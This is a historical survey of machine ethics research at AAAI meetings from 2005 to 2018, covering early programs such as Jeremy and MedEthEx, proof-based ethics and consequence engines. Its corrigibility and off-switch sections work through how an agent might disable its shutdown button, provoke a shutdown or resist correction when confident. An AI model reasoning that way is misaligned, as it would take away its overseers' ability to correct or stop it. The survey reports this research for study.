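# From the 2005 AAAI Machine Ethics Symposium to the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society

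## The 2005 symposium and its attempts to compute ethics

The AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) is a yearly academic conference on the moral and social questions that artificial intelligence raises. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), through its special interest group on AI, have run it together since 2018. AAAI had already hosted a small symposium on machine ethics in November 2005, when it was still called the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. Machine ethics is the study of how to make machines behave ethically towards people and other machines.

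AAAI is a membership society for AI researchers. It holds a main annual conference, series of symposia in spring, summer and fall, and several specialised conferences, including AIES. These formats differ a good deal in standing. The annual conference draws thousands of people, and a large committee referees the papers and rejects most of them. A workshop is a day or so of talks attached to that conference, and the few researchers who propose it also choose the papers. A symposium meets apart from the main conference and brings a few dozen people together for two or three days on one theme. Review is lighter, and the papers may later appear as a technical report. Neither a workshop nor a symposium is guaranteed a successor, so a run of them on similar themes need not amount to a tradition.

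AAAI held the machine ethics symposium in parallel with seven others on 4–6 November 2005, at the Hyatt Regency Crystal City in Arlington, Virginia. Its organisers were Michael Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Hartford, Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut, and Chris Armen, a computer scientist at Amherst College. They wanted computer scientists and philosophers to agree on goals for the new field and on the research needed to reach them.

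The organisers wanted to separate machine ethics from the older field of computer ethics, which deals with how people ought to use computers and covers issues such as hacking, privacy and software ownership. In computer ethics, only humans do the ethical reasoning. The organisers thought this was too narrow now that machines were becoming more autonomous, and that much of the public's fear of intelligent machines was really a fear of machines without ethics. They also hoped that programming an ethical theory, which requires making it exact, might reveal faults that philosophers had missed.

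### What would count as an ethical machine

James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, gave the symposium a vocabulary that has outlived it. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, distinguished four kinds of agent:

- An *ethical impact agent* is anything whose actions do good or harm, whether or not anyone intended it. A watch qualifies if it gets its owner to appointments on time.
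- An *implicit ethical agent* has safety or security built into its design, like a cash machine that checks the balance before paying out, or a cockpit device that warns of approaching ground.
- An *explicit ethical agent* works with ethical principles themselves, applies them to varied situations and finds a resolution when they conflict.
- A *full ethical agent* does all this and also has consciousness, intentionality and free will, as a normal adult human does.

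Moor wanted researchers to aim for explicit agents, because full agents might never exist and engineers were already building implicit ones. He did not think a machine needed consciousness to do ethics, any more than a chess program needs it to play chess. He worried more about common sense, which ethical judgement constantly draws on and which computers of the time largely lacked. The classification is still in use, and Czyszczoń (2025) examines how well it fits the European Union's AI Act.

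### Jeremy and the arithmetic of pleasure

AAAI (2005) lists 19 papers and a preface in the symposium's technical report. In their own contribution, the organisers described working prototypes. They named the simplest one Jeremy, after the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who held that the right action is the one likely to bring the greatest net pleasure, counting everybody equally.

*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes how the program Jeremy works. The user describes an action and names a person whom it affects. The user then picks one of five grades for that person's experience, from very pleasurable to very displeasurable, and one of three likelihoods. Jeremy converts the grades into 2, 1, 0, −1 or −2 and the likelihoods into 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. It multiplies each grade by its likelihood, adds up the products for everyone affected, and repeats this for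 each action. The action with the highest total counts as right, and tied actions count as equally right.

Suppose action A is very likely to delight one person and somewhat likely to slightly annoy another. Its score is 2 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.1. Action B is very likely to please both a little, so it scores 1 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.8 = 1.6, and Jeremy recommends it over A.

The arithmetic is simple, and most of the ethical judgment lies in choosing the scale. If "very pleasurable" were worth 3 instead of 2, A would score 1.9 and come out ahead, but Bentham's theory doesn't specify that number. Anderson and colleagues argued that an ideal program could still follow the theory better than people do, since it would always do the arithmetic, would be impartial, and could consider every possible action. Jeremy compares only the actions that a user thinks to enter.

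Anderson and colleagues abandoned the theory for a reason unrelated to the program. Maximising total pleasure can require killing one unimportant person to save five important ones, which most ethicists regard as plainly wrong. They turned instead to W. D. Ross, a British philosopher who in 1930 had proposed seven duties in place of a single principle: keeping promises, making amends, returning favours, treating people as they deserve, doing good, avoiding harm and improving oneself. Each duty is *prima facie*, meaning that it binds unless a stronger one overrides it in a given case.

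Ross's theory fits ordinary moral thinking much better, but it is harder to compute. Its duties conflict, and Ross left the resolution to intuition. A person could then excuse almost anything by claiming that the duty on their side was the weightiest. The theory lacked a procedure for deciding between duties, so Anderson and colleagues set out to have a machine learn one.

### A principle learned from four cases

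The result was MedEthEx, an adviser on medical ethics. The team first presented it that autumn at another AAAI symposium, on AI in the care of the elderly, and published a fuller account in 2006. MedEthEx handles one dilemma. When a competent adult patient has refused a treatment that a health worker recommends, it advises the worker whether to accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind.

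Three duties bear on the answer: avoiding harm, doing good, and respecting the patient's autonomy. Someone scores how well each of the two options meets each duty, from −2 (seriously violated) to +2 (fully satisfied). Only 18 combinations of scores are possible in this dilemma, because there are three levels of harm at stake, three levels of lost benefit, and a refusal that is either fully autonomous or not. Anderson and colleagues trained the program on four of the 18. For each duty, the table shows the score for accepting the refusal minus the score for trying again.

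| The patient refuses | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Autonomy | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a life-saving antibiotic, from long-held religious belief | −4 | −4 | +3 | Accept |
| a drug that would only ease symptoms, because of false rumours | 0 | −2 | +2 | Accept |
| chemotherapy that would add some months of life, convinced that the cancer is not there | −2 | −2 | +2 | Try again |
| simple surgery for a disfiguring facial growth, apparently out of depression | 0 | −4 | +2 | Try again |

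The learning method was inductive logic programming, in which a program searches for logical rules that cover all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. The team made the negative examples by swapping the two options in each case. The program produced four rules, each setting minimums for the three differences, and an option is preferred if it satisfies any one of them. The rule derived from the antibiotic case requires an autonomy difference of at least 3 and puts no limit on the other two duties. Together, the four rules mean that a refusal should be challenged only if it is less than fully autonomous and accepting it would either cause some harm or forfeit a large benefit.

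Applied to all 18 cases, the principle leads to accepting the nine fully autonomous refusals and two of the other nine, and challenging the remaining seven. The principle is sensible, and nobody wrote it in by hand. Anderson and colleagues were pleased that it gave harm more weight than lost benefit, as Ross had thought it should.

How much does this show? Not a great deal, I think most readers would say, once they look at where the answers came from.

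The team took the verdicts from a textbook by Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from its own ethicist, and assumed that other bioethicists would agree. A human also has to supply the scores, and most of the difficulty lies in deciding whether a frightened or depressed patient's refusal is "fully autonomous." The result also depends on which cases are used for training. The facial growth case is the only one of the 18 in which a large lost benefit, without any harm, justifies trying again. A random draw of four cases would miss it 14 times out of 18, and the other three training cases would not lead the program to draw a line there. The team did not test the principle on a second dilemma or against an independent panel. The Andersons returned to AAAI's meetings in 2015 and 2017, and *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* (Hooker and Kim, 2018) later criticized their reliance on expert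 intuition.

### Proof instead of examples

At the symposium, Konstantine Arkoudas, Selmer Bringsjord and Paul Bello, of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, proposed basing trust in a machine on proof rather than testing. Software that has passed every test so far can still fail the next one, whereas a proof holds in every case where its premises hold. *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello, 2006) gives a fuller account, in which a robot may perform an action only if it can prove the action permissible under an ethical code that humans have chosen.

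Engineers first translate the code into a deontic logic, a logic with extra symbols for obligation and permission. The Rensselaer group used one from the philosopher John Horty, which can express that a particular agent ought to see to it that something happens. Standard deontic logic can express only that something ought to be the case, so it is little use for specifying what a particular robot must do. The engineers then add general truths about time and events, and local facts such as the floor plan of a hospital. Theorem-proving software looks for the proof. If the result is inconclusive, the robot stops and people take over.

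Bringsjord and colleagues give an example with two robots in an intensive care unit. One tends a patient on life support, whose organs could save five other people. The other tends a patient in severe pain who needs an expensive drug. The researchers wrote four candidate ethical codes. A harsh utilitarian code obliges the first robot to end life support, and an extended version also obliges the second to delay the drug. A milder code forbids delaying the drug, and its extended version also forbids ending life support. For each code, they used the prover to check whether it follows that both patients get proper care. The prover returned yes only for the extended version of the milder code.

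This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the winning code requires the two things that make up the good outcome. Once the robots can be relied on to meet their obligations, little is left to prove. The proof is useful mainly because it guarantees that the robots' conduct follows from the code and the description of the world. It does not show that the code is good or the description true.

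Bringsjord and colleagues acknowledged other difficulties, including a puzzle from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. In the puzzle, Jones ought to perform an operation, and it ought to be that, if he performs it, he tells the patient that he will. If he does not perform it, he ought not to tell the patient that he will. In fact he does not perform it. Standard deontic logic then yields the contradiction that Jones both ought and ought not to tell the patient. Robots that work beside fallible people would need a logic that can handle such cases. The group also worried about speed. The method cannot work where nobody can write down an ethical code, and the group advised against putting robots in life-or-death situations of that kind.

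Tom Powers proposed a related use of Kant in *Deontological Machine Ethics* (2005). A machine would take the maxim behind a proposed action, check whether it would remain consistent if everyone acted on it, and classify the action as forbidden, permissible or obligatory. Powers suggested supplementing this test with a set of other maxims. But if a new maxim contradicts that set, it is not obvious why the older maxims should take precedence.

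### Learning from cases, and the two directions

Marcello Guarini, by contrast, began without principles. He trained a small neural network, a program that adjusts numerical connections until its outputs match given examples, on cases of killing and allowing to die. The cases varied in motive and consequence and were labeled acceptable or unacceptable. The trained network gave plausible answers to many new cases. In moral philosophy, generalists hold that moral reasoning depends on principles, while particularists think that people can judge case by case without them. The network's performance seems to support particularism, but Guarini concluded that some principles seem necessary for revising moral views, which people often do by noticing what separates two similar cases. A network of this kind also cannot give an argument for its answer.

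Other contributors also worked from examples. Rafal Rzepka and Kenji Araki wanted household robots to infer common opinion about behaviour from word statistics on the web, because they thought most people behave decently without studying ethics. Bruce McLaren's programs retrieved and compared past cases but left the decision to a human.

Wendell Wallach, Colin Allen and Iva Smit supplied terms that can be used to classify most of this work. A top-down approach imposes an ethical theory on the machine, as Jeremy and the Rensselaer proofs do. A bottom-up approach builds a system that works towards a goal or standard, which need not come from a theory. Guarini's network is a fair example. MedEthEx combines the two approaches, since its designers supplied the duties and the program learned how to rank them. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Wallach and Allen later allowed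 for such hybrids in their book *Moral Machines*.

### Torrance's doubt

All these projects assume that a machine which reaches good verdicts for good reasons is doing ethics, at least in Moor's explicit sense. Steve Torrance, of Middlesex University, asked the symposium to consider that it might not be. His *A Robust View of Machine Ethics* sets out the position that only a being that can feel is a genuine subject of moral concern or moral appraisal, and that only organisms, natural or artificial, can feel. On this view, something that is clearly a machine and not an organism has no moral status of its own, however human its behaviour.

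Torrance imagined a computer system that decides each day whether a ski run is safe to open. On the robust view, it would be a mistake to hold this system accountable for a bad decision while granting it no interests, because nothing can be a source of moral action unless it can also be wronged. To support this view, he drew on a tradition in the philosophy of biology which holds that living things have purposes of their own because they maintain themselves, whereas a machine's purposes come from its makers.

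The weak point in Torrance's argument is the step from feeling to organisms. He did not claim to have proved it, and he presented the whole view as one that deserved a hearing. Accepting his view would not have ended the symposium's work. He allowed that programs could model moral reasoning and give useful advice, much as a chess computer helps with analysis without taking part in chess as a human activity. Moor had used chess to argue that consciousness does not matter to competence. The two positions are compatible, because a machine could give excellent moral advice without being the kind of thing that has duties.

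### Hibbard's complaint

Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, made the sharpest criticism of the symposium. The organisers had rejected his paper on machines far more intelligent than people but invited him to bring a poster and a short abstract. He then published a *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics*, in which he made two charges against the technical report.

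Hibbard's technical objection was that every paper on implementing ethics except Guarini's used logic, and that none considered reinforcement learning, in which a system learns behaviour from rewards. He regarded such learning as the essence of intelligence. He argued that what a machine learned for itself would be liable to override ethical rules written in logic, so the ethics had to go into the rewards.

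Hibbard's claim about logic is wrong. Jeremy does arithmetic, and Rzepka and Araki proposed statistics. *The Utilibot Project* (Cloos, 2005) is the clearest counterexample. It describes a household robot that would mop floors, make tea and watch its owner for signs of a stroke, using networks of probabilities to estimate the risks. Its scale of value runs from −1000 for death to +1000 for ideal vital signs, with a fever of 104°F at perhaps −800. A planner then picks the course of action with the best expected result, using a Markov decision process, a model of states, actions, probabilities and rewards that is also the usual mathematical setting for reinforcement learning. Hibbard has a stronger case about learning, because Cloos has the designers set the rewards and leaves a full learning architecture to future research.

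Hibbard also accused the symposium of ignoring what intelligent machines would do to society, above all the nearly total unemployment that would follow once they did every job better and more cheaply than people. He wrote that Bringsjord had raised such dangers only to dismiss them, and that the organisers had rejected his own paper on the subject and at least one other. The table of contents gives him some support, since none of the 19 titles mentions work, wealth or politics. The nearest are papers on the legal status of machines and on social robotics. But titles are weak evidence of what papers cover, and Torrance did touch on how to divide resources fairly between people and machines.

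Hibbard's rejected paper, *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (2005), called for a public movement to regulate the motives of super-intelligent machines and proposed rewarding them for the long-term life satisfaction of all humans. Critics online had already objected that a machine rewarded for signs of human happiness might manufacture huge numbers of smiling dolls. Hibbard replied that a super-intelligent machine would recognise real people better than we do. This reply is weak because a machine could tell dolls from people and still collect the reward for making dolls smile.

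The organisers do not appear to have replied in print. The gap may be due more to their definition of the field than to any fault in the reviewing. They distinguished the conduct of machines from people's use of computers, and mass unemployment fits neither category well, because it could happen even if every machine behaved impeccably and nobody misused one.

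## From occasional meetings to a yearly workshop, 2006 to 2017

The symposium had no immediate sequel at AAAI. In 2006 the magazine *IEEE Intelligent Systems* ran a special issue on machine ethics, with fuller accounts of MedEthEx, the Rensselaer proofs and Powers's Kantian machine. *The status of machine ethics* (Anderson and Anderson, 2007) summarised and assessed the symposium in the journal *Minds and Machines*. In 2011 the Andersons edited a book, *Machine Ethics*, for Cambridge University Press.

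AAAI occasionally returned to related subjects. A 2008 workshop on human-robot interaction covered how dealing with robots might change people's ideas of human identity, consciousness, freedom and moral responsibility. The society's president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, also set up a panel on the long-term future of AI, which met at Asilomar, California, in February 2009. Horvitz and his co-chair, Bart Selman, reported that the panel was generally sceptical of an "intelligence explosion", in which machines rapidly design ever better machines, and of a large-scale loss of human control. The panel still wanted more research on how to understand and verify what complex systems will do. A 2015 workshop in Austin, Texas, included both control and verification in its programme.

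### Austin, 2015

AAAI's annual conference hosted the First International Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Ethics on 25 January 2015. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, edited the papers. The computer science bibliography dblp lists 14 of them (*AAAI Workshop*, 2015).

One of the speakers described the day in the University of Liverpool's *1st International Conference on AI and Ethics* (2015). Nearly all the talks on moral dilemmas used the trolley problem, the philosopher Philippa Foot's case of a bystander who can divert a train from five people onto one. The speakers added a computer that advises the bystander. They asked whether it may lie about who is on the track if the lie leads to the better outcome, and what makes people trust such an adviser so much that they stop using their own judgement.

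The Andersons were there too, and followed up on MedEthEx by asking how serious a patient's failure to take medicine must be before a machine should tell a health worker. They again wanted the machine to learn from cases, and they now proposed an "ethical Turing test", which compares its choices with those of a board of ethicists. The machine then uses the ethicists' explanations to refine its principle. A board is an improvement on one textbook and one in-house ethicist, but the test still defines correctness as agreement with experts, and Hooker and Kim objected to this three years later.

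Other subjects were new. Miles Brundage wrote about the future of work, education and leisure, and Emanuelle Burton, Judy Goldsmith and Nicholas Mattei wrote about teaching AI ethics through science fiction. Participants also discussed Human Rights Watch's proposed ban on autonomous weapons. The main conference covered some of the same subjects. *A Summary of the Twenty-Ninth AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence*, by Morris, Koenig and colleagues (2015), reports that the programme included a tutorial on technological unemployment and a debate on autonomous weapons between Ron Arkin, a roboticist, and Stephen Goose of Human Rights Watch.

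Five of the 14 papers appear, from their titles, to be about keeping very capable AI safe. Hibbard wrote one of them. The 2005 organisers had turned down his earlier paper on super-intelligent machines.

### Proving that a filter works

The Liverpool speaker's own talk was about a robot that will bump into a person to stop them falling down a hole. Alan Winfield's group in Bristol had built it with a "consequence engine". Before the robot moves, the engine simulates each available action and rates the result for everyone involved, for instance 0 for safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for a fall into the hole. If people are equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot chooses a safe action. Otherwise it chooses the action least dangerous for the humans, even if that means a collision.

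The group tested this with small robots playing the humans. With one "human" in danger, the robot always diverted it. With two in danger, the robot rescued at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%.

Tests like these can't show that the engine always picks the most ethical option. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) therefore rewrote the engine as a separate layer that removes the less ethical options and leaves the robot's ordinary software to choose among the rest. They checked this layer by model checking, which explores every possible run of a program to test whether a stated property always holds.

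They first put the whole system in a simulated world, a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle, a robot, and two humans who might wander towards the hole. The model checker proved that the robot always reached its goal. It could not prove that no human ever fell in, because sometimes one did, but it proved that a human never fell in if the robot knew of the danger and had a safe path to that person. The first human never fell in, while the second did with a probability of about 72%.

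This was because the robot could not detect that anyone was in danger until the humans had moved, and its first move took it to a far corner, with the hole between it and the second human.

Dennis and colleagues then tested the engine alone. They gave it four abstract actions, each with any combination of four bad outcomes, and the model checker went through all 16⁴ (65,536) possibilities. The engine selected an action that would put a human in the hole only when every other action would do so too. Similar proofs covered the other outcomes.

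The filter provably follows its priorities, but a simulated person can still fall down the hole most of the time, because the proof covers only the choice among predicted outcomes. The engine predicts the outcome of only one action at a time, so the robot can move into a position from which every option is bad. The engine also can't let a grave harm to the robot outweigh a trivial one to a human, and people have to supply its priorities, a limitation the Rensselaer proofs shared. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) reports that by then Winfield's group had a second engine running on humanoid robots. This engine sampled some of the options instead of evaluating them all.

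The audience in Austin doubted that a separate ethical layer would work in more complicated situations. Many preferred a system that gives every option a single score, or utility, based on both ethics and ordinary goals, and picks the option with the highest score. Another paper at the workshop explains why such a system might be hard to switch off.

### Corrigibility

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it or shut it down. Three of the four researchers worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit organisation in California, and the fourth, Stuart Armstrong, worked at Oxford. They started by observing that an agent which maximises almost any utility function scores more by staying on, so it has a reason to prevent its own shutdown even without an instinct for survival.

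Rewarding an agent for shutting down can give it a reason to disable its shutdown button or to get the button pressed. Suppose the agent's reward is 10 for its normal work and 5 for shutting down, and there is an even chance that the programmers will press the button. Its expected reward is 7.5. If it can disable the button and lose only 1, it gets 9, so it disables the button. If the reward for shutting down is raised to 15, the agent expects 12.5 from leaving the button alone but gets 15 if the programmers press it, so it might do something alarming on purpose to provoke them into pressing it.

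The remedy in the paper builds on an idea from Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*. It adds a correction term to the agent's utility whenever someone presses the button:

correction = (expected normal utility if nobody presses) − (expected shutdown utility if somebody presses)

In the first example the correction is 10 − 5 = 5, which brings shutdown up to 10, the same as normal work. The agent then gains nothing by making a press more or less likely, so it won't accept even a tiny loss to do so. If someone presses the button, the agent shuts down, because the correction is the same whatever it does next.

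Soares and colleagues showed that this fails in two ways. The first concerns other machines that the agent builds. For example, an agent writing software for heavy construction machinery could, with slight effort, make the machinery stop when someone presses the button, but it would not make that effort. Machinery that keeps running makes shutdown worse, but the correction rises by the same amount, so the agent loses nothing.

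The second, stranger failure is that the agent may arrange for its button to be pressed when an outcome is bad. Suppose a coin toss gives the agent a utility of 10 for heads and 0 for tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. It could instead build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. No press would then mean the coin had landed heads, so normal utility given no press is 10, and the correction makes a press worth 10 as well. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though the arm doesn't affect the coin. In a more dangerous setting, an agent could take wild gambles and arrange to be shut down whenever they failed.

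Soares and colleagues thought that a different kind of conditional reasoning might fix the second failure. They were less optimistic about the first, which comes from the balancing itself, and they left the problem open. The examples assume a perfect maximiser with an explicit utility function. No real system in 2015 fit that description, so the examples are little evidence of how likely the behaviour was in practice, but they show that a shutdown button is not a simple add-on for such an agent. More than a decade later, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi proved that no single reward function can meet all of the 2015 requirements across a broad class of environments. He proposed five utilities in strict order of priority, with deference to humans first and the task last, and proved bounds on how often an agent that had learned them imperfectly would break the requirements.

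### Phoenix, 2016

Walsh chaired the second workshop, held in Phoenix, Arizona, on 13 February 2016. Its title now included "Society" as well as "Ethics". The morning's seven talks and six posters ranged from human-like morality for robots to Walsh's argument that a technological singularity may never happen. Jessica Taylor presented "quantilizers", agents that choose at random from, say, the best tenth of their options. The option that scores highest on a flawed measure may exploit the flaw, and a quantilizer seldom picks it. David Abel, James MacGlashan and Michael Littman proposed reinforcement learning as a framework for ethical decisions, more than ten years after Hibbard complained that nobody at the 2005 symposium had considered it.

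Joanna Bryson of the University of Bath spoke about whether machines could deserve moral consideration, which Torrance had tied to the capacity to feel. In *Patiency Is Not a Virtue*, Bryson (2016) argues that people have to decide this. They design both the machines and the ethical system, so they can choose not to build anything to which they would owe obligations, and she thinks they should. In her view, it would be wrong to let a manufacturer or a general shift blame onto a robot. She also holds that designers can leave out suffering, citing as evidence that no existing AI system suffers. This is the weakest step in her argument, since she proposes to stay agnostic about whether machines have experiences at all.

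For the afternoon, Richard Mallah, a member of the workshop's organising committee, arranged short talks by people who had received grants from the Future of Life Institute, as Albrecht, Bouchard and colleagues (2016) report in *Reports of the 2016 AAAI Workshop Program*. The institute, a think tank founded in 2014 to reduce extreme risks from powerful technologies, had used a $10 million donation from Elon Musk to fund research on safe and beneficial AI. The tentative schedule in its *AI, Ethics and Society* (2016) lists three sessions, all called "AI & Safety", which Mallah and the physicist Max Tegmark were to open with an introduction to the grant programme.

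This gave safety about half of the day and brought in different people. Of the 13 researchers scheduled to talk about their projects, only Kaj Sotala also wrote or co-wrote any of the 11 papers in dblp's *AAAI Workshop* (2016). Several of the others worked on the reliability of ordinary machine learning. Percy Liang's subject was how to detect failures, and Fuxin Li's was how to tell when a deep network will be wrong. Benja Fallenstein, who co-wrote *Corrigibility*, spoke on aligning superintelligence with human interests. The grants had grouped these topics together, and the closing panel discussed which research directions were most promising for keeping AI beneficial.

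Two other meetings that year show how quickly interest was spreading. AAAI's spring symposia, held at Stanford on 21–23 March, included one on "Ethical and Moral Considerations in Non-Human Agents" (Amato, Amir and colleagues, 2017, *Reports of the AAAI 2016 Spring Symposium Series*). On 9 July a workshop took place in New York, just before the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, which AAAI does not run on its own. Michael Wooldridge, Peter Millican and Paula Boddington of Oxford organised it with Christopher Megone of Leeds. The programme in the University of Oxford's *Ethics for Artificial Intelligence* covers transparent robots, automated trading, law and superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute supported this workshop too, with money for bursaries.

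### San Francisco, 2017, and the off-switch game

Walsh also chaired the third workshop, on 4 February 2017, with a committee of Boddington, Brundage, Bryson, Goldsmith and Benjamin Kuipers. The programme in AAAI's *3rd International Workshop on AI, Ethics and Society* opens with a talk on why AI practitioners need ethics teaching. Milind Tambe gave the invited talk, on AI for social good. The Andersons came back and, with Vincent Berenz, presented a working version of their case-based approach. The day ended with a panel on value alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what people want or value.

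The session before lunch began with a talk called "The Off Switch", about a problem that *Corrigibility* had left open. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) made the robot unsure of its goal. It tries to do what is best for a human but does not know exactly what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human to decide whether to switch it off.

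Say the robot thinks its action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The human knows the true value and decides rationally.

| The robot's choice | If the action is good (0.6) | If the action is bad (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the human | +10 | 0 | 6 |

The robot does best by waiting for the human's decision, because the human blocks the action only when it would do harm. The robot has no reason to disable the switch, since a press is useful information about what the human wants. In *Corrigibility*, a press carried no such information, and the agent had to be given extra utility to accept it.

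If the human sometimes makes mistakes, and judges good and bad actions correctly with the same probability *p*, waiting is worth 10*p* − 4. At 80% accuracy, waiting is worth 4, which is still better than acting. At 50%, it is worth only 1, and the robot does better to ignore her. The break-even point is 60%, which is also how often the robot's own best guess is right. A robot that was 95% sure of its action would wait only for a human who was right more than 95% of the time.

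Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a more general result, for a human whose errors are likelier when little is at stake and a robot whose belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting over the robot's next best choice is

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

where π′ is the rate at which the human's chance of approving rises with the action's value, and Pr(C) is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. Uncertainty therefore favours waiting. A firm opinion that the human often overrules counts against it. This is sometimes as it should be: the paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which ought not to offer the toddler an off switch. Designers can't just make the robot as unsure as possible, either, because it would then be of little use.

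The worrying case is a robot that is confident and wrong. Soares and colleagues had already dismissed uncertainty about goals as a general solution for this reason. They imagined programmers who tell an agent to maximise people's inner satisfaction and leave it to find out what produces that. The agent might study which drugs work best, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people, because the rule it learns by is wrong. The off-switch game assumes that this rule is sound. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct, so the two papers disagree less than they first appear to.

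Later work also weakened the result for perfectly rational humans. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) let each side know things the other does not. In their example, an assistant has code for deleting files and can see whether it suits an old or a new operating system, but only the human knows which system the computer runs. If the assistant always asks first, the best average payoff is 1. If it runs the old-system code without asking and asks only about the new, riskier code, the average is 1.75. Under the best policy, then, the assistant sometimes acts without asking a rational human, and giving her more information can make it defer less.

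### How much came from 2005

The organisers counted the Austin workshop as the first, Phoenix as the second and San Francisco as the third. The 2017 announcement says that the workshop follows those at the 2015 and 2016 conferences, and does not mention the 2005 symposium. None of the symposium's three organisers was on the 2017 committee.

Yet some of the same people kept taking part. The Andersons spoke at two of the three workshops, and Hibbard had a paper at the first. In Hokkaido University's *Morality here and there* (2015), an attendee from the university, where Rzepka and Araki did their work on common opinion, described meeting both Andersons in Austin and discussing the state of machine ethics. The attendee also hoped to test moral algorithms on people from different cultures.

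The papers' references divide in much the same way. Dennis and colleagues cite the Andersons and Powers. *Corrigibility* and *The Off-Switch Game* cite nobody from the symposium, and draw instead on decision theory, economics and earlier warnings about advanced AI, including, in one of the papers, a 1951 broadcast by Alan Turing. The older machine ethics was now one subject among several at a meeting that other people had founded. However, the organisers may have used the word "first" only because the annual conference had not hosted such a workshop before, so it is weaker evidence of a break than it seems.

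## The founding of a joint conference in 2018

In 2018 a conference replaced the workshop. ACM's special interest group on AI (SIGAI) published the first notice of it, *New Conference* (2017), on 20 September 2017, less than five months before the meeting. Researchers had six weeks to submit papers, and the organisers had not yet named a programme chair for law.

The organisers gave only broad reasons for founding the conference. In their call for papers, AIES's *AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society*, they wrote that AI was becoming a larger part of people's lives and raising concerns about value alignment, biased data, regulation and lost jobs. They thought addressing these concerns required people from many disciplines, and they wanted a scientific setting for the work. They did not mention the earlier workshops or explain why a workshop was no longer enough.

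SIGAI's motives are easier to trace. By the summer of 2017 it had two new ethics officers, Benjamin Kuipers and Nicholas Mattei. Koenig, Das and colleagues (2017), in *ACM SIGAI Activity Report*, announced that SIGAI would sponsor more conferences and promote discussion of the responsible use of AI. A year later, Koenig, Das and colleagues (2018), in *ACM SIGAI Activity Report*, reported that it had done both through the founding of AIES. SIGAI already ran a job fair and a doctoral consortium with AAAI, so a joint conference was not a large step.

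The best evidence on AAAI's side is two years older. *Who Speaks for AI?* (Eaton, Dietterich and colleagues, 2015) collected short essays by leading researchers on whether AI's societies should speak for the field in public. Francesca Rossi, of IBM and the University of Padova, wanted the big AI conferences to regularly host discussions of AI's social impact and ethics. Maria Gini argued that society should decide which values a self-driving car acts on, and that conferences had a duty to bring in other disciplines. Thomas Dietterich, then AAAI's president, reported that AAAI had formed an ethics committee, which Rossi co-chaired. Rossi became one of the new conference's programme chairs and sat on its steering committee with Subbarao Kambhampati, another of the essayists.

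But none of the essayists proposed a separate conference. Rossi asked existing meetings to make room, and Toby Walsh, who chaired the 2016 and 2017 workshops, complained that AI already had too many rival conferences. The essays show what some of the later founders cared about, but they are poor evidence of how anyone decided to start the conference.

### Money, reviewers and proceedings

SIGAI took a 50 per cent financial stake. AAAI had published the Austin papers as a technical report, Walsh's *Artificial Intelligence and Ethics, Papers from the 2015 AAAI Workshop* (2015), whereas ACM published the 2018 papers as formal conference proceedings. Computer scientists build careers on such publications, but journals in some other fields refuse work that has already appeared in proceedings. The organisers therefore let authors print a one-page abstract with a link to the full paper. Judging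 by the page numbers in dblp's *AIES 2018* (2018), only four papers appeared that way, and one of them, on kidney exchange, was also presented at AAAI's main conference that week.

The conference received 162 submissions, and AIES's *Program Guide* (2018) lists 60 papers, of which 32 had a talk as well as a poster. The Austin meeting had 14 papers. More than 300 people registered for the 2018 conference, which sold out, while AAAI had limited each of its workshops the year before to between 25 and 65 people.

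The outside sponsors were IBM, DeepMind's ethics unit, the accountancy firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, Tulane University and two charities concerned with catastrophic risk, the Future of Life Institute and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. Their money helped to lower fees and pay for speakers, social events and the attendance of 20 doctoral students. The Partnership on AI, which large technology companies had founded, sponsored the prize for best paper. Companies that build AI thus helped fund a meeting on its ethics, and one of them employed a programme chair.

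Each of the four areas had one of these chairs: Rossi for AI, the economist Jason Furman for jobs, Gary Marchant for law and Huw Price for philosophy. AI had 16 of the talks, law and philosophy had eight each, and jobs had none, only an invited lecture. Walsh and three members of his 2017 workshop committee, Paula Boddington, Judy Goldsmith and Kuipers, served on the new programme committee.

### New Orleans, 1–3 February 2018

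The conference opened with a public evening at Tulane on 1 February, and the main sessions followed over the next two days. The abstract of the organisers' retrospective, *1st AAAI/ACM Conference on Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Society* (2018), dates the event to 13 February, apparently because the dash is missing from "1–3".

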